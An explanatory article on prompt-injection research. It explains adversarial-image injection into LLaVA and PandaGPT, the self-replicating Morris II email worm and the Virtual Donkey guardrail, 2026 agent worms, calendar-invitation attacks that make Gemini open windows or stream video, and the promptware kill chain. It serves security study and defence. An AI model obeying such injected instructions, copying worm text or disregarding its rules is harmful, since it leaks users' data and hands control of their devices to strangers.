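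The simplest approach, writing the instruction on the picture or speaking it in the recording, failed on the two open-source models the group tested, LLaVA and PandaGPT. They turned instead to adversarial perturbations, small calculated changes that researchers had long used to make image classifiers give wrong answers. The attacker looks for a change δ to the picture x that minimises

L(M(q, x + δ), y),

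where M is the model, q a question the user is likely to ask, y the text the attacker wants and L a measure of how far the model's output is from y. The attacker calculates how each pixel affects L, moves every pixel a small step in the direction that reduces it, and repeats this many times, working through the target text piece by piece.

This is enough to make the model give one chosen answer, such as a link to a phishing site. To control the rest of the conversation, the attacker makes the model begin with a statement that it will follow a certain instruction. The chatbot processes the conversation again before each new answer, including that statement, so it keeps following the instruction. In the examples, LLaVA talked like a pirate and PandaGPT kept mentioning Italy, and both could still discuss the original picture or sound.

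These were proofs of concept, and the paper gives no success rates. The promise appears in the chatbot's first answer, where an attentive user would see it. In his Black Hat Europe talk, *Indirect Prompt Injection Into LLMs Using Images and Sounds*, Nassi (2023) added that each model needs its own perturbation, that people may be able to see the perturbation, and that compressing the file may weaken the attack. He left open whether the attack could work on ChatGPT or Google's Bard, whose weights an attacker does not have. He expected threats to LLMs to become "a real concern in the near future" because so many products were adopting the models.

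### What carries over from cars to language models

Nassi gives no reason on his homepage for his change of subject, but the two subjects are technically related. In both, a system acts on input that strangers can tamper with, so an attacker can manipulate the system without breaking into it.

The errors are different, however. A Tesla that brakes for a projected stop sign has misread the scene, but its reaction would be right if the sign were real. The attacker can trigger only reactions that the manufacturer built in, such as braking or a warning. A language model can read an email correctly but mistake a sentence in it for an instruction to follow. The attacker can then request any action the application can perform. The hidden-image attack involves both errors. The altered pixels mislead the part of the model that processes images, which causes the model to write the attacker's instruction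 and then follow it.

This also limits which defences carry over. GhostBusters checks whether a sign is real, but a similar check would not protect an assistant from a malicious email, because the email's text is real. The assistant has to work out whether the writer is entitled to give it instructions.

LLaVA and PandaGPT could only respond with text. Nassi's group later used the Morris II worm and calendar invitations to attack assistants that could also send emails or control devices. The researchers rated the attacks on Gemini using a risk standard from the car industry.

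### Image-borne injection in late 2026

Attackers can still plant instructions through images. *Walking the Embedding Space* (October 2026) uses an image to carry the instruction in an attack meant to extract stored documents from a retrieval-augmented generation system, in which an application fetches such documents and gives them to the model with the user's request. The paper treats injection through images as an established technique, citing Bagdasaryan and colleagues, among others. It also notes that the defences used in practice, such as classifiers that look for instructions, examine text but not the pixels of an accompanying image.

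The Israeli programming writer Ran Bar-Zik (2026) tried a much simpler method, which he described in a Hebrew blog post on 22 November, *Yes, Prompt Injection Is Alive and Well in Images Even in Late 2026*. He added an invisible layer of text to a PDF of an article that asked for a rude Aramaic word in the title of the first slide of any presentation made from it. Models from OpenAI and Grok complied. The request broke no safety rule, so there was no reason to refuse it. Bar-Zik argues that sending an email with an attachment can be just as harmless in itself and still embarrass the user.

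His demonstration used text in a PDF, and he mentions only in passing that images work too. But the method doesn't require access to the model's weights or calculated noise, and those requirements were the main obstacles in 2023.

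## Attacks on AI assistants through emails and calendar invitations

Nassi's first attack on assistants that can act for their users was a worm that spreads by email.

### Morris II

A computer worm is malware that copies itself from one machine to another. In *Here Comes The AI Worm*, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) made one out of text and named it Morris II, after the internet worm of 1988. In the paper's first version, from March 2024, they used both text and images to attack Gemini Pro, GPT-4 and LLaVA. The results below come from the January 2025 revision, which covers only text.

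The worm targets email assistants that use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) to look up related emails before writing a new one. It spreads in four steps:

1. The attacker emails a user, whose assistant adds the message to its searchable database.
2. The user later asks for a draft. The assistant fetches the stored emails most similar to the request, which may include the attacker's.
3. The model follows the attacker's instructions. It copies the hostile text into the draft and adds private details from the other fetched emails.
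4. The user sends the draft, and the recipient's assistant stores it in turn.

The hostile text has three parts. A jailbreak, j, makes the model disregard its rules, r tells it to repeat the text, and m tells it what harm to do. If G is the model and ‖ means "followed by", the attacker needs

G(a ‖ j ‖ r ‖ m ‖ b) → a′ ‖ j ‖ r ‖ m ‖ p ‖ b′,

where a, b, a′ and b′ are harmless text and p is the result of the harmful task, such as a list of private details. Because j, r and m come out unchanged, the output can infect the next assistant.

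The worm controls what the assistant writes but not whom it writes to, so it exposes the user's private details to the user's own contacts, not to the attacker. It can also spread spam or phishing links.

Cohen and colleagues tested the worm on an assistant they wrote, which ran on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. They filled its mailboxes with real emails from the Enron dataset, 100 from each of 20 employees of the American energy company. When the assistant fetched 20 emails per request, about 20% of its replies and expanded drafts contained both an exact copy of the worm and private data. The researchers therefore expected one new infection for every five emails.

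That rate depends heavily on the size of the mailbox. The mailboxes held only about 100 emails each, so a random selection of 20 would include the worm a fifth of the time. In a mailbox of 10,000, the attacker's email would have to match the victim's topic much more closely. The researchers found that the worm's opening words also affect how often the assistant retrieves it. When the assistant fetched 70% of a mailbox, it picked up a worm that began with a description of Enron 77.1% of the time, slightly more than the 70% expected by chance, but one that began with congratulations only 19.5% of the time.

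Assistants usually copied the worm once they had fetched it. The researchers simulated chains of 20 employees and put the worm among the fetched emails at every step. The worm copied itself and extracted data more than 90% of the time until the eleventh step, but only 40% to 80% of the time by the twentieth, depending on how many other emails the model had to read. Claude 3.5 Sonnet copied it almost every time, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell to 64%. These models date from 2024, so current assistants may behave differently.

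Some of the extracted data was wrong. With ten emails to draw on, 26% of the addresses that Gemini 1.5 Flash listed did not appear in any of them, and this rose to 37% with 100 emails. The model often invented an address from a person's name.

### The Virtual Donkey

Cohen and colleagues also designed a guardrail, a check placed around a model to detect or block harmful inputs, outputs or actions. Their guardrail, called Virtual Donkey, looks for copying because the worm must copy itself to spread. It compares each draft with the emails the model read, using three standard measures of text overlap, and a small classifier decides whether the match is suspicious. If it is, the user gets a warning.

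On emails similar to its training data, the guardrail caught every worm (a true-positive rate of 1.0) and raised a false alarm on 1.5% of harmless drafts, or about one in 66. The researchers then changed the worm's task, the jailbreak or the emails:

| What they changed | Worms caught | False alarms | False alarms when set to catch every worm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task: write like a cowboy | 100% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
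| Task: add a phishing link | 99.3% | 1.3% | 82.2% |
| Task: advertise a shop | 99.9% | 1.6% | 87.7% |
| Jailbreak: 20 others | 98.8% | 2.6% | 48.6% |
| Emails: Hillary Clinton's | 93.6% | 12.3% | 86.4% |

The guardrail therefore works well on most unfamiliar worms, but guaranteeing that it catches them all would usually make it unusable. Catching 98.8% of copies would cut infections from one per five emails to about one per 400. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test attackers who adapt to the guardrail. Such an attacker could try to make the model reword the worm instead of copying it.

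### From a test assistant to working agents

Morris II has spread only in a test setup used by Cohen and colleagues, who did not try it on existing products because they did not want to release a worm. To spread, it needs assistants that automatically store and reuse incoming mail, and users who send a draft without noticing the extra text. Cohen and colleagues say that Microsoft's Copilot and Gemini for Google Workspace already store and reuse mail automatically. They concede that a user could see the worm, and that the private data would stay visible even if an attacker hid the instructions.

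The researchers said they wanted to warn people early enough to prevent such worms. A laboratory demonstration is enough for that warning, but it can't show how fast a worm would spread through a commercial product.

By 2026, other researchers had built worms for AI agents in actual use. An agent is a program in which a language model uses tools to carry out tasks, often for long periods without supervision. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on unmodified copies of OpenClaw, an open-source agent with more than 40,000 active installations. The worm writes itself into a file that the agent loads every time it starts, so the worm does not depend on a search finding it. The attack succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials and spread over up to five hops.

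Zhang and colleagues dismiss the setting of Morris II as a toy, which is fair. They describe earlier worms as limited to one hop, which overlooks the 20-step chains. OpenClaw's own sandbox, which isolates the agent's actions from the rest of the computer, stopped their worm completely, but none of the real configurations they examined had the necessary controls switched on.

In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, Zha and Wang (2026) sent a worm between three different open-source agent systems. After the first message, the worm spread without any human action, because the agents regularly reread their saved tasks and passed it on.

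*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a different kind of worm, which carries its own language model to find flaws in ordinary software and work out how to exploit them. Over seven days, it spread to an average of 61.8% of the machines in an isolated network of 33. Because the model is the attacker's tool rather than its target, a guardrail against hostile prompts would not help.

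All three teams used isolated test networks, but the first two still answered the objection that self-replicating prompts work only on an assistant built for the purpose.

### Calendar invitations to Gemini

Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) had already attacked a commercial product in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, which targeted Google's Gemini assistants on the web, on phones and in Google Assistant. They used only their own accounts and devices.

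In most of the attacks, the attacker sends a calendar invitation with instructions in its title. When the user asks Gemini about upcoming events, its calendar agent reads the titles and passes them to the main model. Google designed Gemini so that only the main model could start another agent. The attacker gets around this by telling the main model to wait until the user says something like "thanks" and then start the agent the attacker wants.

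The attacker needs the victim's email address, and the victim's settings must let the invitation into the calendar. Attacks that open other apps work only on Android. Nassi and colleagues rated 14 scenarios:

| Risk | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| Critical | Streaming video of the user through Zoom; opening the windows at home; stealing emails; a worm |
| Very high | Stealing meeting titles; phishing |
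| High | Abusive speech; switching on the boiler; controlling the lights; locating the user |
| Medium | Spam; deleting or adding calendar events; downloading a file |
| Low | Disinformation |

Nassi and his colleagues report that 73% of the threats they analysed pose a high to critical risk, but 10 of 14 threats is 71%. The published figure fits 11 of 15, so they probably counted video streaming twice, once through an invitation and once through an email.

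They also describe all 14 scenarios as demonstrated, but their account supports only 11. For disinformation, they rely on another researcher's earlier demonstration. They infer from their success with a spam link that phishing would work, and from their theft of email subject lines that a worm would.

### How the risk score works

The researchers adapted the car-industry standard ISO/SAE 21434. A threat's impact is the worst of its financial, operational, safety and privacy effects. Its likelihood is the average of six factors, each scored from 0 to 3, where a higher score means an easier attack:

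| Factor | Most scenarios | Phishing |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 3 | 3 |
| Expertise | 2 | 2 |
| Window of opportunity | 3 | 3 |
| Knowledge of the target | 2 | 2 |
| Preparation time | 3 | 3 |
| User interaction | 2 | 0 |
| Average | 2.5 | 2.17 |

An average of at least 2.4 counts as "very likely", and one from 1.8 up to 2.4 as "likely". Phishing scores lower because the victim also has to enter a password or other details. A matrix then combines likelihood with impact. An attack with critical impact is a critical risk if it is very likely and a very high risk if it is likely.

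Small changes in the scoring would not alter the main result. If any one factor were a point lower, most scenarios would average 2.33 and become "likely", but the same ten would still rate high or above. The word "likely" is misleading because the score measures how easy an attack is, not how often attackers attempt it or how often it works. The researchers give no success rates. Because the score is an average, cheap equipment can also offset the need for a victim to cooperate, so phishing still counts as likely.

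### Google's response

Nassi and colleagues reported the attacks to Google on 22 February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to fix them. Google added more user confirmations before sensitive actions, stricter handling of suspicious links and better classifiers to detect injected instructions. Google said in a statement for the paper that it had tested the fixes internally by rerunning the original attacks and many variations.

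Google thanked the researchers but called their techniques "theoretical". That may be true of the worm, but the researchers had filmed Gemini opening windows and starting a Zoom call. These were controlled demonstrations in which the researchers attacked only themselves.

The researchers propose a set of defences, such as isolating agents from one another and checking with the user before acting on outside content. They estimate that this set would reduce the risks to between very low and medium. They did not measure the effect of Google's fixes.

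The estimate is also fragile. The new scores are based on the assumption that an attacker would now need a cluster of graphics processors, expert skills, inside knowledge and months of preparation. The scores of 1, 1, 3, 0, 0 and 2 average 1.17, just under the 1.2 limit for "unlikely". One more point would change the rating to "moderately likely" and return the threats with a critical impact to high risk.

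In December 2025 the security company Noma Security published GeminiJack, an attack on Gemini Enterprise that let an attacker steal data just by sharing a document or calendar invitation. This gives some reason to doubt Google's earlier fixes, because the same route was still open in Gemini Enterprise. It doesn't prove that those fixes failed, since the attack affected a different Gemini product.

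Nassi and his co-authors wanted to change the industry's view that attacks on deployed AI systems need rare expertise, expensive hardware or inside access. The Gemini attacks are evidence against that view. They compared their study to the 2015 remote hacking of a Jeep, which changed attitudes to car security. They also believed that, in early 2025, LLM applications were more vulnerable to promptware than to traditional memory attacks such as buffer overflows, but they made no comparison that could establish this.

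### The promptware kill chain

Cohen, Bitton and Nassi used the word "PromptWare" in the title of an August 2024 paper. In that study, the attacker was a user of the application. The hostile prompt made the model examine what it could access in the application and choose its next step based on what it found. The researchers used this attack to disrupt a service and alter a database table.

A kill chain is a list of the stages of an attack, which defenders use to find places to interrupt it. Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, a paper Nassi wrote with them and Schneier, divided promptware into seven stages. They fit his two main attacks as follows:

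| Stage | What happens | Morris II | Gemini invitations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Hostile text reaches the model | Email | Invitation |
| Privilege escalation | The model disregards its limits | Role-play | Delayed command |
| Reconnaissance | The prompt explores what it can reach | None | None |
| Persistence | The text survives for later use | Email database | Calendar |
| Command and control | The attacker sends new orders | None | None |
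| Lateral movement | The attack spreads | Other users' assistants | Other agents and apps |
| Actions on objective | The attacker's goal | Data exposure, spam | Surveillance, control of the home |

The line on Nassi's homepage addressed to AI summarisers is a small example of the first stage, injection.

The team surveyed 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026. Only two used prompts for command and control. In one, from October 2024, instructions saved in ChatGPT's memory made it fetch new commands from a public website. In the other, from January 2026, Microsoft Copilot repeatedly fetched new prompts from the attacker's server. No attack covered more than five stages.

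Brodt and colleagues see a trend towards longer attacks. In their table, 22 of the 36 attacks covered at least four stages, with none in 2023, seven in 2024 and 15 since. (They write "at least twenty-one" in the abstract and "at least fifteen" in the introduction.) But the team chose prominent cases, many of them researchers' demonstrations, so the trend shows what has become possible as assistants gained memory and tools, not necessarily what criminals do.

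### Can anyone fix prompt injection?

Language models can follow instructions in a stranger's email because they receive it in the same sequence of text as the developer's rules and the user's request. SQL injection exploits a similar weakness in databases, where an attacker enters commands in place of the data a program expects. Programmers can prevent that by sending commands and data separately, but current language models have no equally dependable separation, and filters catch only some hostile text. Brodt and colleagues therefore use the kill chain to argue that defenders should assume an attacker will get in and concentrate on stopping the later stages, for example by protecting the assistant's memory and limiting its tools.

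The advice is good, but it may still be possible to prevent injection in an application built on such a model. In their own review of defences, the team classes some designs as prevention, including ones that use a separate model to process untrusted text. They rate the loss of usability as high, because the assistant can no longer combine everything it reads in one conversation. A company with a narrow task could well accept that loss, though it may be unacceptable for a general-purpose assistant.

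The 2026 worm studies support the emphasis on later stages. OpenClaw's sandbox stopped AgentWorm without making the model better at recognising hostile text. Zha and Wang designed a defence that prevents an agent from rereading suspect saved text while the agent can still take risky actions. The defence blocked every attack they had demonstrated, but they tested it on only one of their three systems.

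### Is promptware malware?

The comparison with malware fits Morris II well, since it copies itself and does harm wherever it spreads. It fits other attacks less well, because computers execute conventional malware predictably, whereas a hostile prompt may work on a model once and fail the next time. A prompt can also do only what the application has permission to do. Brodt and colleagues acknowledge both differences but still consider promptware a new class of malware.

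Satoshi Matsuoka, a computer scientist at Japan's RIKEN research institute, uses "promptware" only for text that temporarily hijacks a clean model (*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, 2026). He separates this from hostile instructions that remain in an assistant's memory and from malicious code in a software package, and warns that people often confuse the three. In the kill chain, by contrast, poisoned memory is one stage of promptware.

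The difference matters after an attack, because neither deleting the hostile email nor replacing the model removes an instruction the assistant has already saved. Matsuoka's categories are therefore more useful for working out what to clean up, and the kill chain for deciding where to put defences. In both approaches, an assistant's permissions largely determine how much damage an attack can do.
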